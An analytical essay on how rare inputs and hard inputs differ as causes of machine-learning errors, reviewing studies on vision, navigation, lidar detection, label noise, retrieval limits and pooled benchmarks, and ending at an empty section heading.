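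Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong. Counting the objects in a picture that meet some condition is probably the best current example of a short, ordinary request that models fail.

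It's a fairly weak example, though. The leading models answer nearly all of the exam's prompts correctly on any one attempt, so they fail only occasionally, at a task where people expect no failures. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from prompts on which at least one of five earlier models had made a mistake in four attempts, which makes such requests look harder than they are in ordinary use. They chose prompts that people would find relatable, which doesn't establish that users ask them often. No published result from late 2026 appears to show a short, common request that the best models fail most of the time.

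Reading an analogue clock was a stronger example earlier in the year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the best model's accuracy on ClockBench as 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for humans. Much stronger models have come out since, so the model's figure may be out of date.

On the exam, extra reasoning improved results far less for visual prompts than for text and symbolic ones. This suggests that models often fail to take in the relevant part of an image, since more reasoning should have helped more if the main problem were too many steps. But splitting questions improved counting in *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, so a request like the one about the mugs may be hard for both reasons.

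### Text that can continue in many ways

A text corpus makes it possible to study open answers on a large scale, because it records what came next each time a phrase occurred. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared these records with the predictions of the Pythia models, whose training data are public. For a given context, the empirical next-token distribution is:

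p(token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

The spread of this distribution measures how open the context is. Its entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, is zero if the same token always follows and grows as more continuations become likely. To measure the mismatch between the corpus distribution p and the model's distribution q, Izzo used the total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p − q|

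This measure is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no tokens. The sample contained about 84,000 contexts of different lengths and frequencies.

Most of the worst mismatches involved rare contexts. In the worst-fitting tenth of the sample, the median context occurred only twice, so the corpus gave almost no information about what else could have followed. Surprisingly, among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the model with 12 billion parameters tended to match the corpus worse when the context was more open, as measured by entropy. The rank correlation between entropy and mismatch in this group was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the contexts identically.

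For example, the line of code "@Expose" followed by "private String" occurs 14,151 times. A variable name comes next, and it could be almost anything. The entropy of the next token is 5.74, the same as for about 310 equally likely tokens. The model's entropy was 6.91, equivalent to about 1,000 tokens, and the mismatch was 0.79. By contrast, a full stop, a blank line and then "A:" on its own line occurs 7.2 million times and almost always continues the same way. The mismatch there was 0.00.

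Sampling noise probably doesn't explain a mismatch as large as 0.79. If 310 tokens were equally likely, a sample of 14,151 observations would differ from the true distribution by only about 0.06 on average. Real variable names are less evenly distributed, so the noise is probably larger than 0.06, but it is unlikely to come close to 0.79.

The mismatch adds to the error that openness already causes. A model's expected loss on a context has two parts:

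expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

No model can reduce the entropy H(p) for that context. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from giving the wrong probabilities, and it is always at least 2 × TV². In the code example, the extra loss is at least 1.25, on top of the unavoidable 5.74. Attributing all of the high loss here to ambiguity would overlook the part that a better model could remove.

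Among frequent contexts with high entropy, longer ones also had a smaller mismatch, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Izzo suggests that a longer input may allow the network to express more kinds of distribution. Another possible explanation is that the model was trained on few short inputs. Its training sequences were 2,048 tokens long, so predictions from only a few tokens with nothing before them contributed little to the training loss. If this explains the pattern, some of the mismatch comes from testing the model on fragments without the text that usually precedes them.

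The Pythia models are also much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the 12-billion-parameter version began training with incorrect settings. The correlation is good evidence about that model, but current models may represent uncertainty better.

### Small classes and difficult classes

Many methods for training image classifiers on long-tailed data give extra weight to errors on rare classes. In *Divide, Weight, and Route*, Wei, Ouyang and Ye (2025) object that weighting by frequency "conflates rarity with difficulty". They used a version of CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in which the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest. Accuracy correlated only weakly with class size. The model learned some rare classes well and did poorly on some moderately frequent ones.

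Class size still makes a large difference on average. With standard training, accuracy was 66.1% for classes with more than 100 images, 37.3% for those with 20 to 100 and 10.6% for those with fewer than 20. An average of 10.6% means that at most about a fifth of the smallest classes could have reached 50%. A standard model therefore learns few rare classes well, although frequency alone can't identify which classes will be hard.

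Wei and colleagues weighted classes by both size and difficulty, estimating difficulty from the model's uncertainty and past accuracy. Their best result, an overall accuracy of 51.7%, came from an equal mixture of the two weights and was higher than with either weight alone. This suggests that the two measures contain different information.

In a later study, *Beyond Static Costs*, Shinde, Shrey and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim on weaker evidence. For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10-LT, they measured the average entropy of a model's predictions partway through training and compared it with the final accuracy on that class. The rank correlation was −0.94, so classes with more uncertain predictions tended to end up with lower accuracy. They conclude that entropy reflects a class's intrinsic difficulty, not just its number of images.

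The correlation between entropy and accuracy can't establish why a class is hard. Both come from the same model, and a model usually makes more mistakes on classes where its predictions are uncertain, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. A class that is hard only because it has few images will probably also have high entropy and low accuracy.

Comparing accuracy with class counts would be a better check. In CIFAR-10-LT, class sizes usually decrease in a fixed order. At this experiment's imbalance ratio of 50, that order would give 5,000 images of airplanes, about 3,240 of cars, 570 of dogs and 240 of horses. Shinde and colleagues call airplanes and cars easy, and dogs and horses hard. If they used this order, the easy classes are also the two largest, and class size would explain these four examples just as well as intrinsic difficulty.

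Their observation about the ordinary version of CIFAR-10 is more convincing. Every class has the same number of training images, so class counts can't explain why their network was noticeably less accurate on dogs and cats than on airplanes. The reason may be that dogs vary more in shape and texture.

### Rare and hard episodes on city streets

Classes are a coarse way to divide inputs. Xia and colleagues scored individual episodes of urban navigation for both rarity and difficulty, so their data show how many hard inputs are common. They collected about 500 hours of video filmed by people walking through 30 cities, cut it into ten-frame episodes at one frame per second, and used software to reconstruct each walker's path. Their model takes the first five frames and a nearby goal as input and plans the next five positions. They set aside 287,820 episodes, called the mining set, to search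 for the long tail.

The rarity score starts from a list of features for each episode. A feature combines an object, its rough position and the walker's movement, such as a scooter close by on the left while the walker slows down. The score borrows inverse document frequency from search engines, which use it to give unusual words more weight:

IDF(a) = log[(N + 1) / (DF(a) + 1)]

rarity of episode i = Σ IDF(a) / √|Fᵢ|

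Here N is the number of episodes, DF(a) is the number that contain feature a, and the sum runs over Fᵢ, the set of features in episode i. With natural logarithms, a feature that appears in 1 of every 10 episodes has an IDF of about 2.3, and a feature that appears in 1 of every 10,000 has an IDF of about 9.2.

Dividing by the square root of the number of features only partly corrects for that number. An episode with 16 features that each appear in a tenth of all episodes scores 16 × 2.3 / 4 = 9.2, the same as an episode whose only feature appears in one of every 10,000 episodes. A busy street full of ordinary things can therefore count as rare, although an unusual combination of ordinary things may deserve a high score.

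Xia and colleagues measured difficulty by two errors of their own model: the average distance between the planned and actual positions, and the distance at the final position. They combined the worst 3% of episodes on each measure into a hard set that covers 4.92% of the mining set, or about 14,160 episodes. Only about a third of the episodes with the worst average error also had the worst final error (3% + 3% − 4.92% = 1.08%), so the choice of error measure affects which episodes count as hard.

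They report that 24.18% of hard episodes are rare and 14.48% of rare episodes are hard. Both percentages describe the same overlap, so together they determine the size of the rare set:

rare share = 4.92% × 24.18% / 14.48% ≈ 8.2%

But the paper defines rare episodes as the top 5% by rarity score. With that cut-off, the rare and hard sets would be almost the same size, so the two overlap percentages would be almost equal. At least one of the published figures must be wrong or refer to a different cut-off. The table shows roughly how many episodes are in each group if both overlap percentages are correct.

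| | Hard | Not hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | 3,420 | 20,220 | 23,650 |
| **Not rare** | 10,740 | 253,440 | 264,170 |
| **Total** | 14,160 | 273,660 | 287,820 |

The main result holds despite the discrepancy. About three-quarters of the hard episodes are not rare, and the share would be larger if the 24.18% figure were wrong. Rare episodes are still hard about three times as often as average (14.48 / 4.92 ≈ 2.9), or nearly five times as often if the 14.48% figure is wrong and the rare set really is 5%. Some of this association may come from crowded scenes, which tend to get higher rarity scores and may also be harder to navigate.

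Some of the hard episodes involved crowds and cyclists, which are common in cities. Xia and colleagues grouped similar scenes and had a larger model review the failures, with access to the frames that came next. When the walker stopped in a dense crowd, the main problems were the plan and the shape of the path. Around scooters and cyclists, the model being tested more often misjudged what would happen next or the risk of a collision.

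Some of the hard episodes may not reflect poor planning by the model. The path that one person took is treated as the correct answer, but another person might sensibly have passed a group on the other side. Software also reconstructed these paths from video, so a reconstruction error can look like a planning error. The reviewing model received the reconstructed path as its reference, so it cannot easily detect errors in that path.

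A fine-tuning experiment gives some idea of how much of the error is reducible. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned their model on hard episodes, random episodes or both. They tested each version on a separate set of episodes and on a fixed hard subset chosen by the original model's errors. The table gives the average distance from the actual path in metres.

| Further training | Error on all test episodes | Error on the fixed hard subset |
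|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 | 0.286 |
| Random episodes | 0.091 | 0.277 |
| Hard episodes | 0.121 | 0.230 |
| Hard and random episodes | 0.093 | 0.217 |

Training on hard episodes alone reduced the error on the hard subset by about 20%, but raised the overall error by 29%. If the subset makes up about 5% of the test episodes, as in the mining set, the error on the other 95% rose from about 0.084 to 0.115 metres. The model may have learned to predict sudden stops and turns where walkers keep going. Adding random episodes to the training data removed almost all of the added error and gave the lowest error on the hard subset.

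The row for random episodes is a control for regression to the mean, which could improve a retrained model's results on the hard subset because the original model's errors determined that subset. Random episodes reduced the error on that subset by only 3%, compared with 24% for the mixture, so most of the improvement probably came from the hard examples. No version was trained on rare episodes, so the experiment can't show whether choosing examples by rarity would have worked as well.

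Even after the best training, the error on the hard subset was more than twice the overall error. More hard examples might reduce it further, unless most of the remaining error comes from badly reconstructed paths and streets where the walker could have gone either way. Watching a sample of the remaining failures would help determine whether it does.

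## Does more training data fix both kinds of weakness?

More training data usually helps with rare inputs, as long as it contains the rare pattern. Whether it helps with hard inputs depends on why the model fails. The difference matters when deciding how to spend a labelling budget, because people can label only a small part of what a fleet of cars records.

Jiang and colleagues, whose detector finds vehicles in laser scans, made an early and explicit case for choosing rare inputs over hard ones. They argue that more data can fix errors on rare vehicles but not on hard ones. If they are right, a team that labels its detector's worst mistakes will waste much of its budget on cars that are too distant or too well hidden to improve the detector.

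### How Waymo looked for rare vehicles

The researchers trained the detector on human labels for 10% of the recordings in their training set and withheld the labels for the other 90%. They used various methods to choose 1,268 tracks, about 3% of the remainder, whose labels they would reveal. A track is one object followed through a recording.

One of the two measures of rarity was the density score −log p(x), calculated from the detector's features after these were compressed to 10 numbers per object.

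The other uses five detectors that differ only in their random starting values. Let s_j be detector j's confidence that the object is there, or 0 if it misses the object, and let s̄ be the mean of the five. Then:

disagreement = (1/5) Σ (s_j − s̄)²

Detectors can disagree about an object because it is unfamiliar or because the scan is unclear. To keep only the unfamiliar objects, the researchers set the score to zero unless the object was less than 50 metres away and had more than 200 laser points on it. Suppose three detectors find a flatbed trailer with a confidence of 0.8 and two miss it, giving a disagreement score of 0.154. The trailer keeps that score at 20 metres if it has more than 200 laser points on it, but at 70 metres its score is zero.

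The dataset doesn't record which vehicles are rare, so the researchers used size as a stand-in. They counted a vehicle as large if its longest side was at least 7 metres. Vehicles between 3 and 7 metres make up 96% of the total.

| How the researchers chose the tracks | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.60% |
| High disagreement | 13.72% |
| High disagreement, leaving out distant objects and those with few laser points | 24.61% |
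| Low density | 30.60% |
| Low density, with the same objects left out | 31.86% |

Leaving out the hard objects nearly doubled the share of large vehicles among those the detectors disagreed about. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that rare and hard are different properties. Part of the increase may be due to vehicle size. A lorry reflects more laser points than a car at the same distance, so a minimum of 200 points favours large vehicles whether or not they are rare.

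### What the detector gained

The researchers then retrained the detector with the new labels and used it to label the remaining tracks. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds most vehicles with few false alarms.

| Extra tracks with human labels | All vehicles | Large vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.350 |
| Random | 0.873 | 0.355 |
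| Largest true errors | 0.865 | 0.341 |
| High disagreement | 0.869 | 0.353 |
| High disagreement, hard objects left out | 0.886 | 0.478 |
| Low density | 0.882 | 0.483 |
| Large vehicles, chosen by their true size | 0.869 | 0.583 |
| Every track | 0.895 | 0.602 |

Choosing tracks by the detector's true errors worked slightly worse than choosing at random, even though it used labels a real team wouldn't have. Compared with adding no labels, it slightly improved the overall score but not the score on large vehicles. Labelling large vehicles raised that score from 0.350 to 0.583, which is the paper's most direct evidence that more data can fix a weakness caused by rarity.

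Another comparison supports this. The researchers built an auto-labeller, a stronger program that combines several scans to label tracks no person has looked at. With its labels and no extra human ones, the detector scored 0.902 on all vehicles, slightly better than with human labels for everything. On large vehicles it scored only 0.419, compared with 0.602 with full human labelling. Further human labels therefore helped much more with large vehicles than with ordinary cars, where they added very little. Adding human labels for 3% of tracks, chosen for low density and again excluding the hard objects, raised the auto-labelled detector's score on large vehicles to 0.571.

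However, size is an imperfect proxy for rarity. Labelling the vehicles the detector judged largest gave 0.498 on large vehicles, better than either rarity score without the auto-labeller. But it gave only 0.865 overall, probably because it missed vehicles that are rare in other ways.

More data cannot fix every rare case either. Some of the rarest objects by density were labelling mistakes. In a supplementary test with a stricter standard for box position, a detector trained on every human label scored 0.730 on all vehicles and 0.178 on the rarest 5%.

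The evidence about hard objects is weaker. Jiang and colleagues found that labelling the worst errors was a poor way to improve the detector as a whole. They report average precision by vehicle size, but not for distant or hidden vehicles, so their results don't show whether the labelling improved detection of these hard vehicles.

### Atypical images and wrong labels

Wrong labels are a clearer case of errors that more data of the same kind won't fix. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a network's behaviour in training can distinguish mislabelled images from atypical ones. Its training sets, built from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, contained 60% typical images, 20% atypical images and 20% images with randomly shuffled labels.

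"Atypical" had two definitions. In one, typical images appeared twice in the training set and atypical images appeared once. In the other, atypical images were those least consistent with the rest of the dataset, according to an existing score.

During training, the researchers ranked the images by the probability the network gave to each image's label. Without any intervention, atypical and mislabelled images both fell to the bottom of the ranking, and by the end it was impossible to separate them. An engineer who looked only at confidence could not have known which of these images to relabel.

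The intervention was data augmentation, which creates variants of an image by flipping or cropping it. Standard augmentation did this to every image. Targeted augmentation did it to every image for the first three passes through the data, then only to the 20% with the lowest probabilities. Atypical images rose in the ranking under both methods, while mislabelled ones mostly stayed at the bottom. This makes sense because a variant of an unusual frog helps the network connect it with other frogs, whereas a "truck" label on a frog still conflicts with the other frogs' labels. Late in training, some mislabelled images also rose under standard augmentation, probably because the network had memorised them, but targeted augmentation kept the two groups separate throughout.

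The effect on test accuracy was mixed.

| Definition of atypical | Augmentation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears once, not twice | None | 60.7% | 36.7% |
| | Standard | 67.7% | 54.3% |
| | Targeted | 83.1% | 48.8% |
| Inconsistent with other images | None | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| | Standard | 77.0% | 60.4% |
| | Targeted | 85.4% | 56.4% |

Targeted augmentation worked better than standard augmentation on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that the original CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so its ordinary images may need augmentation too. An intervention that is useful for diagnosis is therefore not always the best way to train.

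Seedat and colleagues found that random labels are also the easiest kind of mistake to detect. A wolf labelled "dog" would probably be harder to tell apart from an atypical dog. But developers need some way to tell them apart, because the wrong remedy can do harm. Li and colleagues warn that privacy methods which stop a model from memorising noise also discard atypical examples it needs.

### Can a model learn its hard cases?

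Training on a model's hard cases can reduce its errors on them, so "hard" does not mean "irreducible". In Xia and colleagues' street navigation experiments, further training on hard episodes mixed with random ones cut the error on a fixed hard subset by 24%. Unlike the Waymo team, they measured the result on the hard cases themselves.

Similar evidence comes from language models. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) had each model make five attempts at every problem in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They then trained separate copies of the model on the easiest tenth of the problems, the hardest tenth or a random tenth. The table gives the rise in test accuracy in percentage points.

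| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest problems helped every model the most, but it beat training on random problems by only 1 to 5 points. Some of the gain on school maths may come from learning to present answers in the form the marking program requires. On a much harder competition exam, only the copy of Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest problems improved, and it did so by one question out of 15.

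The training method explains why easy problems taught the stronger models so little. It is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a problem, each of which earns a reward r_i of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage of attempt i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

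If a model's attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts and a pass rate of p, the chance of a mixed result is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is about 57% if the model passes a problem 10% of the time, 8% if it passes 99% of the time, and zero if it never passes.

Trial and error can be useless on problems that a model always fails, so these need a different kind of training, such as learning from demonstrations. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) describes one such method for agents that follow spoken or written directions. The training program collects the instructions on which every sampled attempt failed, then trains the agent to imitate an expert's route for each.

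GSM8K problems have definite answers, so few of the hardest ones are likely to be ambiguous. If a dataset's answer key had many errors, the hardest tenth of its problems would contain a lot of them, and training on those problems could make the model worse. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy on maths tests fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers increased. The loss was already measurable at 20% to 30%, and existing improvements to the training algorithm didn't prevent it. An engineer should therefore check the answer key before training on a model's failures.

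Sometimes a model has the capacity to handle hard cases but doesn't learn to under ordinary training. In *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*, a network represented a pedestrian following a group much as it represented people walking without such interactions, so its representation missed the cues that set the case apart. Park and colleagues tested capacity directly by training an existing predictor with their own method and scoring it on the same training data. It improved on every measure of tail error, so the network didn't need to be larger to fit those cases. Because the test used training data, it doesn't show how well the network would handle new hard cases.

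### Cases that need a different model or input

More examples hardly help if the model's design is the obstacle. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, give an example from search. An embedding model turns each document and each query into a vector, a list of d numbers, and returns the documents whose vectors best match the query's. To be able to return every possible set of k documents out of n, it needs at least this many numbers per vector:

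d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, and 2γ is the margin by which the right documents must outscore the others. With a million documents, sets of 1,000 and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 3,296 dimensions. Most large-scale search systems use fewer than 1,000. More training data can't change this minimum.

The researchers also built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. Its queries are simple, such as "Who likes apples?", and each has two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100 results. Training one model on similar examples raised the share of right documents in its top 10 from almost nothing to at most 2.8%. On a version with just 46 documents, the best embedding model found less than 60% of the right documents in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language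 model given all the documents and queries at once, answered all 1,000 queries correctly.

The formula doesn't explain the failure on the small version. For 46 documents and pairs of answers, it requires only three numbers per vector. The researchers found a working set of vectors with 12 numbers each, and the models they tested use at least 1,024. Some other weakness in how these models turn text into vectors must be involved. The practical result for an engineer is still the same, because training on similar examples barely helped, while a different kind of model solved the task.

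Changing the input can also help. A car mostly hidden behind a lorry in one laser scan may have been in plain view a second earlier, so a detector that receives several scans could find it.

The result of an intervention can be hard to interpret. *VLN-MME* (2025) examined 25 navigation tasks that every open model had failed. Advice from a stronger model helped one navigator considerably, while examples of likely mistakes helped only modestly. The researchers infer that the navigator could already find its way but planned badly. But the stronger model may have done the difficult part itself, so the result doesn't establish what the navigator could have done alone.

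### Rare facts that a model has already stored

Kandpal and colleagues showed that deleting the relevant documents from the training data makes a model worse at answering questions about rare facts, which suggests that more data would help. But Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) that the strongest language models have already stored most of the rare facts they fail to produce.

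Researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the name of the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the missing name or date when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions without the article, two about where Oasis played its first gig and two about which band played its first gig at that club. They took eight responses to each question and required more than half to be right.

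Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it answered without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the obscure ones. It therefore failed to recall about 40% of all the obscure facts, though it had encoded roughly six in seven of those. Reasoning before answering raised its recall by 20 percentage points for obscure facts and 11 for popular ones.

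Smaller models, by contrast, often failed to encode the facts at all. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. A larger model or more data would help with facts a model has not encoded. For facts it has encoded, Calderon and colleagues recommend more reasoning or changes to post-training.

Their definitions exaggerate the difference between storing and knowing, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as storing a fact but must answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. The same definitions apply to popular and obscure facts, though, so they don't easily explain the gap between the two groups. More importantly, the researchers didn't train any model on extra documents. Popular facts, which probably appear in more documents, were also easier to recall, so additional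 documents might improve recall as well as storage.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

An engineer who knows only that an input is hard can't tell which remedy will work. They can find out by changing one thing at a time and measuring the error on similar cases kept out of training.

| What reduces the error | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More examples of the same pattern | Too few in the training data | Collect more, or use the existing ones more often |
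| A corrected label | A mistake in the answer key | Relabel or remove the faulty examples |
| More reasoning on the same question | Knowledge the model has but can't readily use | Allow reasoning, or change the later stages of training |
| A different model with the same data and input | The model's design or size | Replace the model |
| A fuller or clearer input | Missing information | Add a sensor, supply context or ask the user |
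| Nothing tried so far | Possibly irreducible error | Let the model abstain |

A positive result is more informative than a negative one. If 3% more data doesn't help, 30% might, or the training method may be making poor use of the new examples.

New data also has to contain the right examples in a suitable mix. *M4World* (2026), a model that generates driving video, often had fewer than five training clips of a rare object, and general driving footage didn't reliably teach it to draw such objects on request. The researchers therefore trained a small add-on for each object, using half rare clips and half ordinary ones, and left the main model unchanged so that it wouldn't lose its other abilities. The ordinary clips serve the same purpose as the random episodes that Xia and colleagues mixed in with their hard ones.

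Abstaining makes sense when a likely mistake would cost more than a refusal:

abstain if P(wrong) × cost of a mistake > cost of abstaining

Of the pedestrians at the kerb, 30% step out with no visible warning. If hitting one is at least 1,000 times as bad as slowing down, the car should slow down whenever the chance of hitting one is above 0.1%. It should therefore slow down for these pedestrians however good its forecasts are.

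This rule works only if the model's estimate of its own error is roughly right. A digit reader trained on few flat-topped 3s may assign a 99% probability to one being a 7, and then it won't abstain. Training on more of them could correct both the answer and the overconfidence.

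## What does a test conceal when it mixes rare and hard inputs?

Two models with opposite weaknesses can get the same score on a test that pools rare and hard inputs. In an invented example, a company has two models, A and B, that answer customers' questions. It groups the questions by how rarely their subjects appear in a large sample of training text, and by how often a reference panel of other models gets them wrong. Because A and B aren't on the panel, each question stays in the same group whichever of them the company tests.

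| Kind of question | Share of use | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and easy | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Common and hard | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Rare and easy | 4% | 2% | 27% |
| Rare and hard | 1% | 60% | 60% |

The company counts the last three rows as its long tail and tests both models on a sample of these questions, in the same proportions as customers ask them. A's error is (5 × 40% + 4 × 2% + 1 × 60%) / 10 = 26.8%. B's error is (5 × 20% + 4 × 27% + 1 × 60%) / 10, which is also 26.8%. Across all questions, both models have an error of 3.58%.

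The two models still need different work. More than half of A's errors come from common but hard questions, and the company would have to find out why A fails them. B fails more than a quarter of the rare questions that the panel finds easy, probably because its training data had too few examples of their subjects. If more training data brought that error rate down to 2%, B's overall error rate would fall from 3.58% to 2.58%. The same data would hardly help A, which already handles those questions.

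Suppose the company then enters a new market, where customers ask about the rare subjects three times as often. The four shares become 80%, 5%, 12% and 3%. A's overall error rises to 4.84% and B's to 6.84%, so B now makes about 40% more mistakes than A. The company could have predicted this from the four separate error rates, but not from the pooled one.

Repeating the pooled test would give A an error of 20.2% on the new long tail, down from 26.8%, even though A hasn't changed and its customers see more mistakes than before. The error is lower because rare, easy questions now make up 60% of the tail instead of 40%.

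### A pooled test of shopping searches

Some published benchmarks mix rare and hard inputs in a similar way. *RAIR* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can judge if a product fits a search on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Its "long-tail hard subset" contains 10,931 search-product pairs. About 46% of the searches list many requirements, and about 10% exclude something, as in "sugar-free cereal". The other 44% need specialist knowledge or reasoning, such as knowing that "13900" is a computer processor. The researchers looked for this last kind among infrequent searches, but searches with many requirements or an exclusion need not be rare.

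They then had an in-house model judge each pair eight times and discarded the pairs it got right more than five times. The test therefore excludes rare searches that were easy for this model.

When the prompt included the site's rules for relevance, GPT-5 judged 84.5% of an ordinary subset correctly and 68.1% of the long-tail subset. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, scored 83.0% and 60.9%. Lu and colleagues conclude that closed models have an advantage in "complex, long-tail scenarios".

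The 7.2-point gap on the long-tail subset doesn't show which kind of search GPT-5 handles better than Qwen. GPT-5 could be about 16 points better on searches with many requirements and no better on the rest, or about 16 points better on searches that need knowledge or reasoning and no better on the rest. An engineer who wanted to improve Qwen would work on checking several requirements in the first case and on obscure product knowledge in the second. The researchers counted the searches of each type, so they could have reported a separate accuracy for each without collecting new labels. They instead break down the errors by the rule a model misapplied, such as the one on product categories.

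### Mistakes as a stand-in for rare groups

Testers often don't know which inputs belong to rare groups, because labelling the groups is expensive. One shortcut is to treat the inputs a model gets wrong as a sample of the rare ones. *ProME* (2026) lists misclassified examples among the signals that current methods use to infer groups without labels.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports figures on how well this works. The method trains a first model for a limited time and collects the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set. It then trains a second model on data in which those examples are repeated many times. Training of the first model has to stop early because a model trained for long enough may fit every example and leave the error set empty.

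One of their four datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, about 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so a model can do well by looking at the background alone. Models trained the standard way do worst on waterbirds on land. In CelebA, where the model sorts celebrity faces into blond and not blond, they do worst on blond men. MultiNLI has the same sentence-pair task as SNLI, and its worst group is pairs whose second sentence contains a negation but neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. CivilComments is a collection of online comments, some of them toxic.

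| Dataset | Worst group's share of the training data | Share of the worst group that is in the error set | Share of the error set that is from the worst group | Implied size of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 5.5% of the data |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 9% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 11% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 31% |

The last column follows from the other three by Bayes' rule:

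P(error) = P(error | group) × P(group) / P(group | error)

For Waterbirds, this is 0.875 × 0.012 / 0.191 ≈ 0.055. The error set contains most of the worst group in every dataset, but most of its examples come from other groups. On MultiNLI, the error set covers nearly a third of the data, and about 98% of it comes from outside the worst group. A tester who used the error set as a sample of the worst group would mostly be measuring performance on other groups.

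Some of those other examples are also rare. Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each Waterbirds group is in the error set, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of each group. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives the make-up of the error set.

| Group | Share of the training data | Share of the error set | First model's approximate error |
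|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19% | 87.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 27% | 38% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 53% | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 72.9% | 1% | 0.1% |

The two groups with the wrong background are both rare and together make up about 46% of the error set. More than half of the set is waterbirds on water, which have the expected background and make up over a fifth of the data. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model gets these wrong because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so it tends to answer "landbird". The imbalance is even greater in CelebA, where blond women are 14% of the training data and about three-quarters of the error set.

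An error set can be useful for training even if it is a poor sample of rare images, because the common images in it also help. On Waterbirds, the second model classified 86.7% of its worst group correctly, compared with 72.6% after standard training. That figure fell to 80.7% when the researchers removed waterbirds on water, a common group, from the error set, but only to 86% when they replaced each image in the set with another from the same group. The method therefore needs roughly the right mix of groups, but the particular images from each group hardly matter.

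The method also depends on someone knowing the rare groups. Liu and colleagues chose its settings using a small validation set that people had labelled by group. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 62.5%.

Mistakes can have causes unrelated to groups. Waterbirds contains some mislabelled images, according to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Dumitras found in *Like Oil and Water* (2025) that methods that use signals such as mistakes to find minority examples fail to separate them from data planted by an attacker.

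### Looking for mistakes with something in common

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, object that misclassified examples don't necessarily share a pattern, and their own method looks only for mistakes that do. They convert images into lists of numbers with CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, then fit a linear classifier for each class to predict which images the original model will get wrong. A linear classifier is too simple to learn each mistake separately, so it has to rely on features that many of them share.

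In one test, a model learned to tell old faces from young ones on data in which most old faces were men and most young faces were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data, but 89% of the images that the linear classifier flagged as likely mistakes. In another test, the researchers took 20 classes and removed many training images of one subclass from each, such as beavers from the aquatic mammals. For 80% of the classes, the caption that best matched the predicted mistakes described the depleted subclass.

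Shared mistakes can thus be a good guide to rare groups when a shortage of examples causes them. Here the researchers had created or strengthened the imbalances themselves, so they knew the cause in advance. They also tried the method on CIFAR-10 without introducing any imbalances, and it picked out white cats on grass and black dogs as hard. Someone would still have to count such images to find out whether they are rare.

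### When do mistakes point to minorities?

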